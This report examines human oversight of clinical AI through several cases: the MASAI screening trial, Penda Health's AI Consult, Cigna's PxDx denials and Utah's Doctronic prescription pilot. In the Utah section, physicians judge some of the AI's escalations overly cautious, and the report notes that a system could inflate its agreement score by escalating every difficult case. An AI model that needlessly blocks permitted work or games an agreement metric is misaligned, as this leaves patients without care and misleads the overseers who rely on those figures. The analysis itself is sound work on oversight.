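The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial supports the claim that using one reader instead of two for most women did no serious harm, but it doesn't prove that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

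The rise in sensitivity comes mainly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 such cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers considered separately, which makes it less likely that the AI mostly found harmless early changes.

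Interval cancers also provide labels that don't depend on the radiologists' judgment. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, it may appear within two years and show that the reading was wrong. Later outcomes rarely show whether a pharmacist was right to approve an order.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see patients without a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge but need not act on. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a heart murmur in an infant and credits the tool with prompting a referral that confirmed a heart defect.

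*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated 5,666 of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians.

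Access to the tool did not at first reduce the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, which was 35% to 40% in both groups. The software calculated warnings for the comparison group too, but did not display them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

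Ranking people by how often they clear a model's warnings can teach them to clear warnings even when the model is wrong. In most areas, the warnings corresponded to real problems. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with green. But for the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate, so pressing officers to clear those warnings might have achieved little.

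Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it.

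After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible. They found no sign that the tool caused harm, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

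Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly, so in both studies the improvement appeared in the records. A tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the records more than it helps patients. But an outcome measured at 14 days would miss some real benefits, such as early referral for a heart defect. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, while the earlier study's main results came from the period of active coaching.

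The trial's most useful result for human oversight comes from Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged whether the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were right.

| Officer's response | Warnings | Response judged justified |
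|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 92% |
| Followed partly | 573 | 15% |
| Did not follow | 232 | 8% |

Reviewers sided with the software here, whereas with medication alerts they often sided with the person who overrode it. They may have been influenced by the software's advice, which they had just assessed. They also had only the record, while the officer had seen the patient and knew what the patient could afford. Even so, a developer who treated these refusals as evidence of bad advice would probably make the tool worse. Only 42 of the warnings contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, too few to show reliably how well officers would catch a dangerous suggestion.

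### Cigna's claim reviews

Human review can also be largely a formality. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checks a patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna covers the procedure. If the diagnosis is not listed, a company doctor signs the denial. According to the report, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

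At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature adds no medical judgment to the software's result, and a model trained on these denials would learn Cigna's list.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit baseless. The company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx and disputed that the plaintiffs' claims had done so.

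The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue but found that the plaintiffs had not properly supported their claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

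*Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The timetable proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

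Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, to decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. NFP, an insurance broker, reports that other states have considered bills on AI in coverage decisions and that a US Senate committee linked claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. California's requirement addresses full automation, but doctors already signed each denial under the PxDx claims system. To address cases like PxDx, a rule would also have to cover what the doctor examines.

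### Time, volume, information and the power to refuse

| Setting | Time | Volume | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts | An interruption while ordering | Up to three alerts per inpatient drug | The record and often the patient | Usually easy, except for mandatory alerts |
| MASAI | A normal reading | One reading for most women, two for a few | The same images as the AI | Full |
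| AI Consult | Part of an 11-minute visit | At first, a red warning in nearly half of visits | The patient and the notes | Full, though Penda tracked unresolved warnings in the earlier study |
| PxDx | 1.2 seconds on average | 300,000 denials in two months | Reportedly no patient file | Formal, with no time to use it |

These settings differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. The medication logs suggest that more information cannot make up for too many alerts, since doctors who know their patients well still dismiss alerts by habit. In MASAI, by contrast, the AI reduced the number of readings and left the radiologists a task they already knew.

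The power to refuse is useful for oversight only if reviewers have the time and information to decide when to use it. A hospital or regulator can check the time in advance by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes a proper review takes, then comparing the result with the staff hours available. The same calculation applies to physicians who review AI prescription renewals. If there aren't enough hours, reviewers will have to skip cases or sign them unread, and the institution should reduce the number of cases or hire more staff before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

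## Case study: Utah's AI prescription pilots

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system run by the company Doctronic to renew some of their prescriptions. Physicians check all of the system's recommendations at first, and it can qualify for lighter review once they have checked enough.

State and federal laws do not ordinarily let software handle prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

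### How a renewal works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The contract allows Doctronic's AI system to renew a licensed clinician's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

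The contract lists about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injections. Methotrexate is not on the list.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician, which the contract calls escalation.

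The contract sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Cases, as first agreed | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

As a further check, pharmacists receive each renewal marked as AI-generated and can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report on how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of.

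The contract names agreement between the system and physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum figure. The number of reviews was therefore the only precise condition for moving to phase two.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one of the two approved renewal in 97% of cases. The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly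 cautious.

The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests, assuming that all the escalations were clinical.

| System's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
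| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The second physician sided with the system in 43 of 65 disputes, or about two thirds. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be between 59% and 74%.

The 97% figure is a generous measure of agreement because only the disputed renewals went to a second physician. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and had also agreed with 91% of them, both physicians would have approved about 85%. The same reviews could then be reported as 85%, 91% or 97% agreement, depending on whether agreement required approval from both physicians, the first physician or either one.

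On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other on about 88% of the recommended renewals. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Physicians would have renewed about 742 of the 1,000 requests, so a system that recommended every renewal would match the first physician 74% of the time, compared with 85% for Doctronic's system (a kappa of about 0.6).

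The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, or a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the physician might not have known that anything was missing. The physicians probably also knew what the system had recommended, so automation bias could have affected their judgments.

### What 250 reviews can rule out

If the true rate of serious events is p, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. So 250 cases without a serious event are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. Another 1,000 cases without a serious event in phase two would lower that limit to about 0.24%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases in total.

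The state later made the condition for advancing stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally supposed to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

The change matters most for less common drugs. Suppose anticoagulants account for 4% of renewals. Under the old rule, physicians would have reviewed only about ten anticoagulant renewals before phase two, and finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. Under the new rule, they review 250, and finding no errors in those would lower the upper limit to 1.2%.

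The result still depends on how the state defines a group. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians would have to review 250 prescriptions in each, or at least 2,250 in total, before all the groups could advance. One class contains aspirin as well as the much riskier anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. If most of the prescriptions reviewed in that class were for aspirin, it could advance with very little evidence about the other two drugs.

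Most groups appear to be far from 250, based on the newest figures. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's data for January to September, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. If only completed requests count, at most two groups could have reached 250 by the end of September. Under the old rule, the whole pilot would have qualified after about four months if the AI had completed requests at an even pace.

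The share the AI completed, about a quarter, is much lower than the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures probably measure different things, since some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list.

Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If physicians reviewed fewer than 600 renewals, those 13 are more than 2% of the total. Doctronic also says that there were no adverse events. Both statements can be true because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The 13 cases are therefore better evidence of what the AI might do alone than the lack of reported harm, which also depends on the physicians' review.

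Phase three would catch few such cases. If they made up 2% of renewals, 1,000 renewals a month would include about 20. A 10% sample would contain about two, and those patients might already have taken the drug.

### One set of reviews, three uses

Each phase-one review protects a patient, counts towards the move to phase two and shows Doctronic where its system departs from physicians' judgment. The contract provides for "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious escalations.

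These uses can conflict. Per 1,000 requests, physicians marked 87 escalations as overly cautious, while both physicians withheld approval from only 22 renewals. A company that tuned its system to reduce total disagreements would therefore mostly make it more permissive. If the tuned system approved 80 requests it used to escalate, and physicians would have renewed 60 of them, the first physician's agreement would fall only from 91% to 89%, but disputed renewals would rise by almost a third, from 65 to 85. In its data sheet, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said officials were in no hurry to reduce it.

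Tuning also makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence for release, because they describe a system the company has since changed. Under the contract signed in October 2025, the count does not restart after a change. The state could require new reviews for the kinds of request that the tuned system treats differently, and keep those reviews out of further tuning.

The reviewers in the first five months were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits when they agree with its product. Nothing published suggests that they judged dishonestly, and two thirds of the second opinions may have favoured the system because the first physicians were too strict. Doctronic also supplied the early risk ratings for the disagreements, which ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

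The contract weakens another incentive to be careful. Patients can still sue over a bad renewal, but the physician named on it has less reason to fear for their licence. The licensing division agreed not to enforce certain conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched".

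The state has since sought outside opinions. Its slides for the board list an independent evaluation, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results. Blind reviews of a random sample would be most useful, especially if the clinicians could consult patients' medical records.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which regulates physicians, did not help to approve the pilot. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

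The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They pointed out that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

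The reply reasonably addressed the danger at the time, but not the board's concern about renewals without reassessment, which applies mainly to the later phases. It also did not address whether the right people had vetted the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes an outside critic who wanted the pilot suspended and redesigned to produce usable long-term information.

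Although the board failed to stop the pilot, its members influenced the rules. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May cites public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards about several risky drugs. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the pilot's drug list and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list, which a physician reviewing a single renewal could not have done.

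The board also set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office. The office now checks new clinical proposals first. Independent clinicians then review them, and the working group and other relevant boards discuss them before applicants revise their plans. The head of the licensing division still signs the agreement, so the boards can criticise a proposal but not veto it.

### The arguments for and against

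The state mainly argues that the pilots will improve access. Officials hope automated renewals will prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors, particularly in rural areas, Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. The May memorandum cites an estimate linking failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. The company says physicians remain involved throughout.

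These figures show the size of the problem but do not measure the pilot's results. After about three months, the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. To show that the system prevents missed doses, the state would need to compare patients who use it with similar patients who do not.

Physicians' organisations object that the system lacks the full clinical picture. The American Medical Association prefers that AI support physicians rather than replace them, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah board, told the Associated Press, speaking for himself, that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months: "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

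According to the memorandum, human clinicians also renew prescriptions with little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without studying each record, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the system with an ideal visit. But by the memorandum's own account, a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

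The office nevertheless recommended encouraging rather than requiring patients to share their health records or accept a free video visit. One of its reasons was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the office asks for current laboratory results before three drugs on the list are released, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of a fourth. Jaiswal and colleagues raised a related objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, quoted in Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

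Responsibility for mistakes is also in dispute. In March, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm and that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since acted on both points. Its memorandum called for removing the malpractice waiver and, in renewal cases, lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a damages cap and compulsory arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to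 them.

### The later pilots

Utah signed a second agreement in the spring, with Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Three more pilots followed in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI renews prescriptions, Expect Fitness plans pelvic-floor therapy, and Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne.

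Nolla's system diagnoses patients and starts treatments, so a mistake can originate with the system rather than with another clinician's earlier decision. The state therefore limits it to mild cases in adults and to drugs applied to the skin. The system must turn away or escalate some patients, including those who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

The conditions for these new treatment pilots are more precise than Doctronic's original ones. Two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply for lighter review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no failure to stop when a safety rule required it. In the last stage, physicians still check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event pauses unsupervised prescribing and restores full review.

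The 95% threshold will need a careful definition. Doctronic's renewals would have failed it if only the first physician's judgment counted (91%) but passed if either physician's approval was enough (97%). If both had to approve, agreement would be about 85%, based on the estimate above. A company could also raise its score by escalating every difficult case, so the state needs to consider the escalation rate.

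Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October announcement also included outside evaluators. Auditing firms and academic health organisations are to examine decision logs, try to defeat the safeguards and vet new proposals. The state mentions about 40 proposals in its slides, and the office has advertised in *Call for Reviewers* (2026) for clinicians to help review them.

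The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026, and it could continue only if the office decided to extend it. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the state has let it continue. As of early December, however, there appears to be no public record of an extension or of any medication group moving to phase two.
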